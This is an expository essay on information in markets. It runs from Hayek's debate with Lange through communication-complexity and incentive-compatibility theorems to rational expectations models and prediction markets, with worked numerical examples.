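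These theorems support Hayek's claim that markets economise on information, but they do little to settle his dispute with Lange. Lange's board would also announce prices and receive quantities in reply, so its messages could be just as short as a market's. Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, concludes that a planner who wants to keep information requirements low can do no better than copy the market exactly, and he asks what use the planner would then be. He adds that better computers cannot change the ranking, since the minimum does not depend on computing power. They can still make the ranking matter less, because sending 2,000 numbers instead of 900, a serious burden by post in 1945, takes almost no effort today.

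The count also leaves out the effort of working out a reply. Segal observes that someone may find it easier to decide whether an object is worth more than 1.5 to her than whether its value is odd or even, although each answer takes one bit. The theorems also assume that people reply honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a mechanism generally needs a larger message space when it must account for people's incentives.

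### Increasing returns and bundles

Convexity allows a short message to be enough. When preferences are convex and no small trade can improve an allocation, no large trade can either, so people need only compare each good's price with the value of having a little more or a little less of it.

Increasing returns break this link. Suppose two farmers divide 10 hectares, and each can earn *x*² from *x* hectares because machinery pays off better on a larger farm. With 5 hectares each, they value a little more land equally, so a small trade gains almost nothing. Together they earn 25 + 25 = 50, while one farmer with all the land would earn 100. The equal split is the worst one possible, but nobody could tell this from the value of the last hectare. An outsider would have to compare what each farmer could earn from every possible amount of land.

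Hurwicz and Xavier Calsamiglia both gave examples in 1977 in which no finite list of numbers is enough to do this. In such cases a competitive price may not exist. Hurwicz explained that a firm with increasing returns that takes prices as given will want to produce either nothing or an unlimited amount, so supply cannot match demand.

Economists have found ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Hurwicz described a "greed process" in his 1960 paper *Optimality and informational efficiency in resource allocation processes*, reprinted in Arrow and Hurwicz (1977). Its equilibria are efficient even with increasing returns or indivisible goods, as long as nobody's choices directly affect anyone else, but it requires more information than competition does. In *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms*, Tian studied a system in which firms charge what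 one more unit costs to make and people also receive or pay transfers. This system needs only finitely many numbers. Its equilibria include the efficient allocations but can also include inefficient ones, so an outsider who sees everyone accept cannot be sure that the outcome is efficient.

Accepting an approximate answer can make the problem much easier. In Calsamiglia's case of two people dividing one good, Nisan and Segal found a procedure that comes within any chosen error of the largest total gain. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of bits people must send. This is a faster increase than in the convex case, where halving the error adds about one bit for each dimension of the message space, but it is still practical. Segal concludes that counting real numbers seriously overstates the difficulty in cases like this.

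Indivisible goods create a more lasting problem when bidders value them in bundles. A left glove is worth little without the right one, so a bidder cannot describe her preferences by valuing each glove separately. Nisan and Segal proved that finding an efficient way to divide *L* objects between two bidders can take 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty bundle. That is 7 numbers for 3 objects, 1,023 for 10 and more than a billion for 30. The hardest case is when one bidder's loss from giving up any bundle exactly equals the other's gain from receiving it. Every division is then equally good, but a slight change in the value of any one bundle could change which division is best, so the bidders have to communicate the value of every bundle.

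Nisan and Segal showed that the communication required can grow exponentially with the number of objects, even if the goal is only to approximate an efficient division and guarantee a better result than giving every object to one bidder. Less communication is needed when the objects are substitutes, because bidders can then find an efficient division fairly quickly by responding to rising prices.

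### When a procedure has to reveal prices

Mount and Reiter showed that competitive prices require communicating the fewest numbers, but not that people need prices to reach an efficient outcome. *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* (Segal, 2005) points out that their result did not rule out reaching one without prices, through a mechanism that is discontinuous or has a slightly larger message space. The standard theorems of welfare economics don't show that prices are necessary either. They establish that the right prices are enough to confirm an efficient allocation, and that someone who knows everything about the economy can calculate such prices, but that person could impose the allocation without using prices.

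An example with one painting and two people shows how Segal closed the gap. Suppose Ann and Ben each value the painting at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and they have talked enough to establish that Ben should have it. What they have said still leaves several possible values for each of them. Ben must be the right owner for every combination of these, so Ann's highest possible value is no more than Ben's lowest. Any number between the two is a price at which Ben would buy and Ann would not, so their conversation has revealed a price even if neither of them mentioned one.

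This also gives the minimum they must communicate. If both value the painting at the same amount, only that price works. Since that amount could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, they need at least four different messages, which takes two bits. Announcing both values would take four bits. Two bits are enough if Ann says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) and Ben then decides who gets the painting.

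For the general case, Segal replaced prices with budget sets. A person's budget set is a list of the alternatives she may choose from, and she accepts a proposal if she likes nothing on her list better. When people trade divisible goods and have smooth, convex preferences, the least revealing budget sets that suffice are those defined by ordinary market prices. When people trade bundles, each bundle may need a separate price for each person. When workers and firms look for partners, the budget sets are lists of available partners, and no money is involved.

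Segal proved that every procedure for achieving a goal must reveal budget sets of this kind exactly when the goal satisfies a condition he called intersection monotonicity. Suppose an outcome is right for all preferences in some range, and each person has a list of the alternatives they never prefer to it in that range. The condition requires the outcome to stay right under any other preferences for which people still prefer nothing on their own lists to it. Efficiency satisfies this condition when everyone always wants more of some divisible good, and approximate efficiency and stable matching also satisfy it, but sharing the gains equally does not. If Ben has to pay Ann half of what the painting is worth to him, his payment must rise with his value, but Ann can't tell from a price he was already willing to pay how much more he would have paid.

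The theorem applies to procedures that must succeed in every case. A procedure that only has to be very likely to succeed may need much less communication. Suppose a town of a million people is considering a bridge that costs 400,000, and each person independently has a 60% chance of valuing it at 1 and otherwise values it at 0. About 600,000 people will want the bridge, so the town can build it without asking anyone and be almost certain that this is efficient. Using prices to prove that it is efficient would require identifying 400,000 people who are each willing to pay 1. Segal sees examples like this as a possible reason for governments to provide public goods.

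### Checking an equilibrium and finding one

The obvious objection is that real markets have no oracle to propose an equilibrium. The theorems count the communication needed to confirm an equilibrium once someone has proposed it, while Hayek's problem was how people who each know a little could reach one.

Segal accepts that verification is unrealistic but defends it as a way to find the minimum communication needed. Any real conversation that ends in an efficient outcome leaves a transcript. The oracle could read it aloud, and each person could confirm that she would have said her lines. Checking an efficient outcome therefore never takes more communication than finding one, so the discouraging results on bundles also apply to real auctions.

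The defence is weaker for results that favour the market, because finding an equilibrium can take far more communication than checking it. People could always go through the possible messages one at a time until they reached one that everyone accepted. If a message has 20 bits, eight people might need as many as 8 × 2²⁰ replies, or about 8.4 million. Segal gives an example in which finding an equilibrium takes exponentially more communication than checking one. Quoting prices can also be a poor way to search. He and Nisan constructed a problem that people can solve with little communication, but it takes an exponential number of questions if an auctioneer may only quote prices and ask what people would buy.

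The search is quick in some cases, such as when a rise in the price of one good always increases demand for the others. Raising the prices of goods in short supply and lowering the prices of goods in surplus then leads to a competitive equilibrium.

Kirzner, an economist at New York University who drew on Mises and Hayek, pressed the objection hardest. He agreed that equilibrium prices would guide people well, but argued that assuming such prices leaves unexplained how a market overcomes dispersed knowledge. Because knowledge is dispersed, prices will often be wrong. Wrong prices are valuable because they create opportunities for profit, and alert entrepreneurs correct other people's mistakes by pursuing those profits. Kirzner also distinguished what people know they don't know from what they have never thought to ask. Someone might go to great trouble to find a telephone number, for example,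 without realizing that it is on the list beside her phone. In the theorems, by contrast, everyone knows her own preferences and all the goods on offer.

Hurwicz replied in the same issue of the *Cato Journal*. He argued that the theorems confirmed Hayek's view that prices use information economically, but only in what he called classical environments, which exclude increasing returns, indivisible goods and effects such as pollution. He then used Kirzner's objection against him. Economists can prove that a competitive equilibrium is efficient, but they have no such result for markets out of equilibrium, and can claim only that those markets tend towards equilibrium. In 1959 Hurwicz, Kenneth Arrow and H. D. Block had identified conditions under which they do, but a year later Herbert Scarf gave examples of competitive markets that do not. Hurwicz gave the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on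 Kirzner's case that free markets are better than planning or other kinds of intervention.

Hurwicz was less convincing about ignorance that people are unaware of. He treated it as ordinary uncertainty, which theories of search and statistical decision already cover. But those theories usually start from a list of possibilities, and the person in Kirzner's example goes wrong because her list omits the right one. Albrecht points out that new products raise a similar problem.

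The experiments by Smith and List are the best evidence that traders can find an equilibrium, since no outside party proposed a price. But most of those experiments involved a single good, whereas Scarf's examples depend on several markets affecting one another.

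## Whether people will report what they know truthfully

The theorems about message spaces assume that people answer honestly. In the wheat market with eight traders, the buyer who values a tonne at 8 pays 6.50 if the price settles in the middle of the range from 6 to 7. If she convinced the others that a tonne was worth only 6.20 to her, the top of the range would fall to 6.20 and its middle to 6.10, so she would save 0.40. In 1972 Hurwicz asked why anyone would follow a mechanism's rules if they could do better by breaking them.

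### Hurwicz's impossibility result

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines a mechanism as incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting her private information truthfully, whatever the others report. Hurwicz proved that no incentive compatible mechanism for exchanging private goods can always reach a Pareto efficient outcome and also be voluntary, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than if she had kept her own goods. Schwartz's *Information in networked world* (2016) states the theorem for two or more people and two or more goods.

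An example with two people and two goods shows why. Suppose a baker has 20 metres of cloth and a farmer has a tonne of wheat. The tonne is worth either 10 or 6 metres of cloth to the baker, depending on how much bread her customers want, and only she knows which. It is worth either 3 or 7 metres to the farmer, depending on how much feed his pigs need, and only he knows which. Half a tonne is worth half as much to each of them. If the baker values wheat more than the farmer does, an efficient mechanism must give her the whole tonne, because otherwise both could gain by trading the rest. If the mechanism is also voluntary, she gives up no more cloth than the wheat is worth to her, and he receives no less than it is worth to him.

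| Baker's report | Farmer's report | Outcome if efficient and voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Baker buys for between 3 and 10 metres |
| 6 | 3 | Baker buys for between 3 and 6 metres |
| 10 | 7 | Baker buys for between 7 and 10 metres |
| 6 | 7 | No trade |

Suppose the true values are 10 and 3. If the rules set a payment above 6 metres, the baker gains by reporting 6, since she then pays 6 at most. If they set a payment of 6 or less, the farmer gains by reporting 7, since he then receives at least 7. So one of them has a reason to lie, whatever payment the rules set. If both lie this way, they don't trade, and they lose the 7 metres they would have gained between them.

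The same problem arises when traders haggle or bid instead of reporting their values to a referee. Suppose that in some form of haggling each person had a strategy that was best whatever the other did. We could then replace the haggling with a clerk who asks for people's true values and carries out those strategies for them. Nobody would gain by lying to the clerk, and the outcome would be the same as before. The table shows that this outcome cannot always be both efficient and voluntary. Economists call the argument about the clerk the revelation principle, and later used it to extend Hurwicz's result to mechanisms in which honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, given what each person expects of the others.

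These failures are widespread. In *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, Hurwicz and Walker (1990) studied continuous mechanisms in which each person does best by reporting truthfully, whatever others report. Whatever people's preferences are, there are others arbitrarily close to them for which such a mechanism gives an inefficient outcome. The exception is an economy that splits into groups with no conflicting interests.

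We can't work out from this how much people lose. The adults in List's experiments could have bluffed about their values, as the baker does, but still realised about 90% of the possible gains.

### Many traders

The buyer in the wheat market can't push the price below 6, because another buyer, who values a tonne at 6, would then want one too. Understating her value can therefore save her at most 0.50. In a market with thousands of traders whose values lie close together, equilibrium prices might range only from 6.49 to 6.51. She could then save at most 0.01, and if she understated her value too much, she would lose a purchase worth 1.50 to her.

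A consumer can usually gain slightly by misreporting her demand, but Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* that this gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows. This holds if the economy grows by adding copies of the same consumers, or if it approaches an economy in which small changes do not make equilibrium prices jump.

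However, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that when everyone in a large economy submits a demand schedule, each person usually gains little by distorting hers, yet the equilibrium can still be far from the competitive one. They had earlier studied a game in which people put goods up for sale and offer money for other goods. With enough players, it has an equilibrium close to the competitive outcome, but also equilibria in which nobody trades.

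In 1979 Peter Hammond considered the extreme case, an economy with a continuum of people, each too small to affect prices. Nobody in a competitive market can then gain by lying. Hammond also proved the converse. As Maskin summarises it, any mechanism in such an economy that is Pareto efficient and incentive compatible must produce the same trades as a market. To see why, suppose some farmers received 7 metres of cloth for a tonne and others received 6. If the amount depended only on what the farmers reported, those who received 6 would copy the reports of those who received 7. People will therefore report honestly only if everyone is offered the same terms, which in an efficient economy amount to market prices.

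Greater numbers have the opposite effect on public goods such as drains and bridges, because each person can hope that the others will pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by George Mailath and Postlewaite on groups that can fund a project only if every member agrees. As the group grows, the probability that it funds the project falls towards zero. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects required unanimity.

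### The extra messages

Economists have also looked for mechanisms that meet a weaker standard than Hurwicz's. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's message only has to be the best reply to the messages that the others actually send. Reiter and Reichelstein calculated how much communication it takes to reach competitive outcomes in this way. With *n* people and *l* goods, the smallest possible message space has roughly

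*n*(*l* − 1) + *l*/(*n* − 1)

dimensions, compared with *n*(*l* − 1) when everyone is honest. For two people and 10 goods, incentives raise the count from 18 to 28. For 100 people and 10 goods, the formula adds only 0.1 to the earlier 900, so in a large economy honesty costs almost nothing in extra messages.

The weaker standard also has drawbacks. Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that some well-known mechanisms that meet it require each person to report everyone's preferences, including those of strangers. In one, a person who plays her part correctly can lose everything she owns because someone else makes a mistake.

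### Was Hayek right about incentives?

Maskin credits Hayek with claiming that efficient mechanisms other than markets need more information than markets do, and that these other mechanisms conflict with people's own interests. Maskin concludes that later theorems confirmed both claims. The first requires that there be no significant externalities, which are effects of one person's choices on others that prices leave out. This condition also excludes public goods. The second claim requires the same condition, and also so many consumers and producers that none has market power.

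Maskin attributes a claim about incentives to Hayek's 1945 essay, based on Hayek's remark that no known alternative to the price system preserved people's freedom to use their own knowledge. This is a generous reading, because the remark leaves open whether people would lie about what they know.

Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, found hardly any emphasis on incentives in Hayek's 1945 essay, and thought this weakened his case against Lange and Lerner. Lerner also wanted to leave decisions to the manager on the spot, and could have used the tin example himself. Makowski and Ostroy found a better objection in Milton Friedman, who argued in 1981 that people have no reason to act on prices if their income doesn't depend on what they do. Their criticism of Hayek applies less to his work as a whole, since he had asked in 1940 what would stop socialist managers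 from cheating.

Makowski and Ostroy argue that competitive markets encourage honesty by paying people what they add to the total gain. The baker and the farmer together gain 7 metres from trading, and neither gains anything without the other, so each adds 7. For each to receive that gain, the baker would have to pay 3 metres and the farmer would have to get 10. The baker then pays what the farmer says the wheat is worth to him, so her own report affects whether she buys but not what she pays. Likewise, the farmer's report affects whether he sells but not what he gets, so neither gains by lying. But the farmer gets 7 metres more than the baker pays, and someone else has to supply the difference.

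This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. Such mechanisms usually need outside money, but they need less of it in the wheat market. Without the buyer who values a tonne at 10, the total gain would fall from 10 to 6. She adds 4, so she should pay 6 and keep a gain of 4. By the same calculation, the other buyer pays 6 and each seller receives 7. The shortfall is therefore 1 per tonne, or 2 in total, on a gain of 10. In the market with a range from 6.49 to 6.51, it would be 0.02 per tonne.

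Makowski and Ostroy proved that a perfectly competitive market is the only mechanism of this type that is voluntary and needs no outside money. They then applied the idea to innovation. An entrepreneur who can develop only one of two products will choose the more valuable one if she receives all the value her product adds. The Lange–Lerner rule for managers does not ensure this. Suppose only one firm can make an instant camera, and each camera costs the same to make. If the firm takes prices as given, it makes no profit however much people value the camera, so nobody has a financial reason to invent it.

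### When information is too small to hide

Honesty is harder to secure when the good has a common value, because a lie can also change what other people think the good is worth. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, note that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method does not extend to this case. Even a small trade can move the price if others believe that the trader knows something, so trading small amounts no longer makes a person harmless.

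McLean and Postlewaite (1999), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, asked when one person's information matters too little to be worth hiding. Suppose three farmers each own a plot of land near the possible route of a new railway. A plot is worth 20 to its owner and 23 to a buyer if the railway comes, and 4 and 7 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and each owner has a private hint that is right 99% of the time. Either way, the plots should go to the buyers, but the owners would like everyone to believe the railway is coming.

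McLean and Postlewaite's solution, applied to this story, is to ask all three owners for their hints, accept the majority's answer and pay slightly less to any owner who disagrees with it.

| Owner's report | Payment if most report a railway | Payment if most report none |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | 22 | 5 |
| No railway | 21 | 6 |

An owner whose hint indicates that there will be no railway can change the majority by lying only when the other two disagree, which has about a 2% chance. She then gains 16. There is a 1% chance that both report a railway, in which case she gains 1 by lying. Otherwise both report no railway and she loses 1 by lying. On average she loses 0.64 by lying, so she tells the truth. If the hints were right only 90% of the time, the other two would disagree 18% of the time and she would gain 2.24 on average by lying.

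McLean and Postlewaite measure a person's influence by how far a false report could shift the probabilities that others would calculate from everyone's reports, adding up the absolute changes. A person's informational size is the smallest number ε for which the chance of a shift larger than ε is at most ε, whatever her true hint and whatever lie she considers. In the example, it is about 0.02 when hints are 99% accurate and about 0.2 when they are 90% accurate. Someone can know a lot and still have a small informational size. Each owner with a 99% accurate hint knows almost everything there is to know, but her neighbours do too, so a false report from her would rarely shift the probabilities much.

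McLean and Postlewaite's main theorem shows that honest reporting is compatible with voluntary participation and near efficiency if everyone's informational size is small enough. The theorem also requires that people's combined information nearly settle the facts, a condition the paper later relaxes. Different hints must also point to different odds, because otherwise the penalties would not favour honesty. People's informational size shrinks when their hints largely repeat one another, or when many people have independent hints about the same fact. But the theorem shows only that a suitable mechanism exists, and its designer has to know how reliable the hints are.

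McLean, Peck and Postlewaite (2004), in *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, gave an example in which a market replaces the designer. Their producers make two types of widget, which we can think of as umbrellas and sunhats. Consumers value an umbrella at 25 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, and a sunhat at 10 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and each producer has a private forecast that is right 80% of the time. Each producer makes one item before the market opens, and consumers judge the weather from the mix of goods on sale.

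Suppose there is one producer, her forecast is for a dry summer and consumers trust her to follow it. A sunhat would sell for 8, which is 80% of 10, but an umbrella would sell for 20, so she makes an umbrella. With two producers, a sunhat would sell for at most 9.40 and an umbrella for at least 12.50, so she would still mislead consumers. With many producers, her choice has almost no effect on what consumers believe. An umbrella then sells for about 25 if her forecast is wrong and almost nothing if it is right, so she expects 5 from an umbrella and 8 from a sunhat. She makes the sunhat, and if the others also follow their forecasts, prices reveal the weather almost perfectly.

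Having a large number of producers does not guarantee this result. If the forecasts were right only 60% of the time, a producer expecting a dry summer would earn 10 on average from an umbrella and 6 from a sunhat, so everyone would make umbrellas. Even with 80% accuracy, there is another equilibrium in which all the producers make umbrellas and the price of 12.50 reveals nothing about the weather. And when prices do reveal the weather, it is too late for the fifth of producers who have already made the wrong product.

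The example also relies on many producers having forecasts of their own. If only one of a thousand had a forecast, consumers who knew this would watch what she made, and she would have as much reason to mislead them as if she were the only producer. Similarly, a trader in a prediction market who alone knows how an event will turn out can profit by bluffing.

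## The case that the argument extends to forecasts

Advocates of prediction markets say people will trade on private information mainly because they can make money from it. They also have to explain how a price could combine many traders' information, and for this they can draw on a theory of prices that economists developed in the 1970s, partly to make Hayek's argument precise.

### The advocates

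Before the World Wide Web existed, the economist Robin Hanson became interested in betting markets as a way for the public to reach an honest consensus on disputed questions. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), he argued that speculative markets excel at combining information and that democracies often fail at it. He proposed that voters decide what they want and speculators bet on which policies would achieve it.

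In such a market, Hanson wrote, everyone is "invited to be paid to correct the current market price". A hydrologist who thinks a contract that pays out if June is dry is too cheap can buy it, then sell it for more once other traders agree with her. The people who trade are confident enough to risk their money and haven't lost too much of it on earlier bets. The contracts are easy to trade because they are identical, don't spoil and can exist in any number, and an official judgment settles their value.

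On the Cato Institute podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the host suggested that prediction markets simply apply the virtues Hayek saw in prices. Hanson agreed "in part", but said that Hayek's point doesn't account for the differences between kinds of markets, and that speculative markets are especially good at aggregating information. He thinks the best reason to believe this is decades of data, not theory. He also cited the poker rule that a player who can't see a fool at the table is the fool and should leave. If less informed traders follow this advice, he argued, fewer people will trade but prices will be more accurate.

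The experimental economist Charles Plott put the idea into practice when he and Kay-Yut Chen studied a market inside Hewlett-Packard where employees traded on future printer sales. By Hanson's count, the market beat the company's official forecasts six times out of eight. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that it used real money, the company subsidised the traders and only a few dozen people took part.

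Wolfers and Zitzewitz trace much of the enthusiasm for prediction markets to the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that asset prices reflect all available information. If a prediction market were efficient, its price would be the best predictor of the event, and adding polls or other information wouldn't improve the forecast. The market could be efficient even if some traders were irrational. If a candidate's fans pushed her contract from 0.60 to 0.70 out of loyalty, better-informed traders could profit by selling until it fell back. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought it unlikely that these markets were literally efficient, but found their early successes encouraging.

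In *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) compared markets with meetings and argued that discussion often leads groups into error. Members follow whoever spoke first, repeat what everyone already knows and end up with more extreme views than they started with. An engineer who knows that a project is running late might say nothing in front of her manager, but she could profit by selling a contract that pays out if the project finishes on time. In an earlier article, *Group Judgments*, Sunstein called this a basis for a "Hayekian critique" of the enthusiasm for political deliberation.

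### Learning from a price

In 2003 the betting exchange Tradesports listed a contract that paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, whose Pentagon agency had planned a prediction market on political risks, left office by the end of August. Early prices implied a chance of about 40%. On July 31 journalists began to cite Pentagon insiders who expected him to resign. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price jumped to around $80 within minutes, hours before the news was widely known. Someone with no Pentagon contacts could have learned from the price alone that something had happened.

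Grossman and Stiglitz (1976), in *Information and Competitive Price Systems*, modelled this kind of learning. Some traders know a fact that affects what an asset will pay, and the rest see only its price. If the supply is fixed and nothing else shifts demand, better news always produces a higher price, so each price corresponds to one piece of news. Traders who have watched prices and payoffs long enough can infer the news from the price.

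Economists call the result a rational expectations equilibrium, in which traders correctly infer what they can from the price and the price still balances supply and demand. Let *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) be the traders' private signals, *P*(*y*) the price and *X*ᵢ(*y*) the amount that trader *i* holds. The functions *P* and *X* form a rational expectations equilibrium if two things are true for every possible *y*:

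- *X*ᵢ(*y*) is the best holding for trader *i*, given her own signal and the fact that everyone's signals together produced the price *P*(*y*).
- The traders' holdings add up to the supply.

The first requirement distinguishes this from an ordinary competitive equilibrium, where a trader treats the price only as what she has to pay.

### Three polls and one price

Sanford Grossman published the best-known model of this kind in 1976, when he was 23. Hu and Qin (2006), in *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations*, set it out in full. An asset will pay an unknown amount *v*. All traders start with the same prior, a normal distribution with mean μ. Trader *i* then sees a private signal

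*y*ᵢ = *v* + εᵢ,

where the errors εᵢ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. Traders are risk-averse, but the risk they are willing to take doesn't depend on their wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.

Suppose a contract pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins, much as Iowa's first contract did. Three equally risk-averse traders start with an estimate of 50 percent, and each then commissions a private poll. The polls put the candidate's vote at 56, 62 and 65 percent. If the prior and each poll have equal variances, each trader should weight the two equally, which gives estimates of 53, 56 and 57.5 percent.

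Suppose first that the traders learn nothing from the price. If they trade only with one another, so that every contract bought is a contract sold, the price settles at the average of their estimates, 55.5. The trader who estimates 53 sells to the other two.

A trader who understands how this price came about can do better. It is halfway between 50 and the average poll, so the average poll must be 2 × 55.5 − 50 = 61. She can then work out what she would have believed if she had seen all three polls:

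(50 + 56 + 62 + 65) / 4 = (50 + 3 × 61) / 4 = 58.25.

The others can make the same calculation, so all three want to buy at 55.5 and nobody wants to sell. That means 55.5 is not a rational expectations equilibrium. The equilibrium price is 58.25, the same as if a newspaper had published all the polls. Anyone who sees 58.25 can again recover the average poll, since (4 × 58.25 − 50) / 3 = 61.

The average of the polls is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that supports as good an inference as the full data. Polls of 50, 60 and 73 would also average 61 and justify the same forecast. The trader whose poll showed 56 gains nothing by looking at it again, because the average already includes it. The price also leaves her better informed. If the prior had a variance of 36, her own poll reduced the variance to 18, and the price reduces it to 9.

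In Grossman's full model, traders must hold a fixed stock of the risky asset, so its price is lower than their estimate to compensate them for the risk. With a discount of 1, the price would be 57.25. The discount doesn't depend on the signals, so traders who know it can add it back and still recover the average of 61.

Grossman concluded that "the equilibrium price summarizes all the information in the market", as quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. He also warned that the result "is not robust" to noise, and that nobody has a reason to pay for information if the price already reveals it.

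The equilibrium also doesn't explain how the polls got into the price, since at 58.25 nobody's demand depends on her own poll. Milgrom (1981), in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*, acknowledged that most of these models don't describe how prices form, and that traders could easily manipulate simple procedures for reaching such equilibria. He instead modeled bidding in which bidders take the price as given and a higher price still conveys better news.

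### Farmers who know only their own crops

Grossman and Stiglitz also described a market closer to Hayek's examples. Each of many isolated farmers knows the size of their own crop but not the total harvest, which will determine the price of grain. The farmers trade futures before they sell the grain. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that the futures price could be a "perfect aggregator" of what the farmers know, so anyone could work out the total harvest from it. But if the harvest were the only uncertainty, farmers who had inferred it from the price would have no risk left to insure against and no reason to trade. Gale and Stiglitz (1989), in *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*, avoided this problem by also making demand for grain unpredictable.

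Suppose three equally risk-averse farmers have crops of 8, 10 and 12 tonnes. In equilibrium, each bears the price risk on 10 tonnes, a third of the total. The farmer with 12 sells futures on 2 tonnes, and the farmer with 8 buys them. If the crops were 6, 9 and 15 tonnes, the farmer with 15 would sell futures on 5 tonnes, and the others would buy 4 and 1. The futures price would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the total. If the price is 9.70 when the total harvest is 30 tonnes and 8.60 when it is 40, someone who has learned the pattern can infer the total from the price before anyone has counted it.

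This works because every farmer reacts to an extra tonne in the same way. If farmers with small crops were much more cautious than farmers with large ones, the futures price would also depend on who had grown what, and a low price could mean either a large harvest or an uneven one. Gale and Stiglitz proved that, in their model, the price always reveals the total only if all the farmers have constant absolute risk aversion, possibly to different degrees, or all have constant relative risk aversion to the same degree. People with constant relative risk aversion put the same share of their wealth at risk however rich they are.

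### Further than Hayek

Hayek's canner used less tin when its price rose, without needing to change her beliefs. Grossman's traders respond to the price as a cost, but they also revise their beliefs when they see it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Prices* (1989) distinguishes these two roles of a price. It limits what people can afford now, and people use it to judge what their choices are likely to cost or bring them later. The two roles can have opposite effects on demand. Grossman and Stiglitz noted that a higher price can even increase demand if buyers take it as a sign of quality.

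Bowles, Kirman and Sethi worried that users of tin who looked for clues in its price might destabilise the market. In Grossman's model everyone does this, but they all interpret the price correctly and so reach the best estimate that their combined information allows. A supporter can therefore say that inference from prices completes Hayek's argument.

The theory also applies to goods with a common value, such as Grossman's asset, whose traders need to learn from one another. The earlier theorems left out such goods; Mount and Reiter's result on message spaces requires private values. *Introduction and lecture guide* (2011), which opens a book on information and learning in markets, names Hayek's ideas as the basis of rational expectations models and describes how learning from market statistics makes up for what individual traders don't know.

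Grossman's conclusion about planning was also stronger than Hayek's. Hayek thought people's adjustments to prices were probably never perfect. Grossman proved that when prices are sufficient statistics, a central planner with all the traders' information could not improve on the market's allocation. Grossman and Stiglitz described this as a formal version of Hayek's claim that prices aggregate information.

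### A forecast as a mechanism

Grossman's traders take the price as given, so bluffing cannot occur in his model. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, fitted prediction markets into standard mechanism design theory to look for rules that would give traders an incentive to be honest.

In his model, the world is in one of a list of possible states, and everyone agrees on the prior probability of each. A person's information is the set of states *S*ᵢ that she can't rule out. She reports this set, instead of trading or stating a probability. The operator keeps only the states that nobody has ruled out and calculates the probability of the event *E* from those:

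*P*(*E* | *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ).

If everyone is honest, the forecast uses everything they know.

The list of states has to be detailed enough. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a well-connected friend would hear of it in advance half the time if it were going to happen. If she has heard nothing, both outcomes are still possible, but the chance of the event has fallen to one third. So the operator must include what she has or hasn't heard in the description of each state.

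Conitzer used proper scoring rules to reward honesty. Under these rules, a forecaster's payment depends on her stated probability and the outcome, and her expected payment is highest when she states what she believes. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% has an expected payment of 0.79 if she says 70% and only 0.75 if she says 90%.

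The operator still has to divide the money. In one of Conitzer's examples, Ann and Ben know the same fact, and Carla knows a different one. Either fact alone puts the chance of an event at 70%, and both together put it at 90%. Suppose the prior was 50%, the event happens, and the operator pays $75 for each point of quadratic score above the score of a 50% forecast.

| How the operator pays | Ann | Ben | Carla | Total |
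|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person for a forecast based on her or his own report | $12 | $12 | $12 | $36 |
| Each for improving the forecast, in the order Ann, Ben, Carla | $12 | $0 | $6 | $18 |
| The average of such payments over all possible orders | $5 | $5 | $8 | $18 |
| Each for what the forecast would lose without that person's report | $0 | $0 | $6 | $6 |

An operator who pays for forecasts separately pays twice for the same fact. Paying each forecaster in turn for improving on the previous forecast avoids this, and the total payment depends only on how much the forecast improves from start to finish. If the event had not happened, the three forecasters would have owed the operator a total of $42. If the chance of the event was 90%, their expected combined gain was $12.

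Paying people in order closely resembles Hanson's market scoring rule, a kind of automated market maker. Anyone may change the current probability, and each person who does receives the difference between the new score and the old one. But the facts behind a probability can be unclear from the number alone, so the last forecaster may be unable to combine everyone's information. Conitzer's version avoids this problem because people report the facts themselves.

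Under the first three methods, each person does best on average by reporting honestly, provided the others do too. But someone who found out what the others knew would usually want to add it to her own report. Under the last method, honesty remains best even for someone who knows everything the others will truthfully report. This method works like the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which pays people what they add to the total gain. Conitzer proved that it is the only method with two properties. If only one person reports, she earns the improvement over the prior, and reporting two facts together earns as much as the first would alone plus what the second would add once the first was known.

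McLean and Postlewaite had noted that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method does not extend to goods with a common value. Conitzer could adapt it to forecasts because the event eventually happens or doesn't, and the operator can make payments depend on the result. In this respect, it is easier to reward honesty about forecasts than about goods, because the buyers and sellers in Hurwicz's theorem have only one another's reports to go on.

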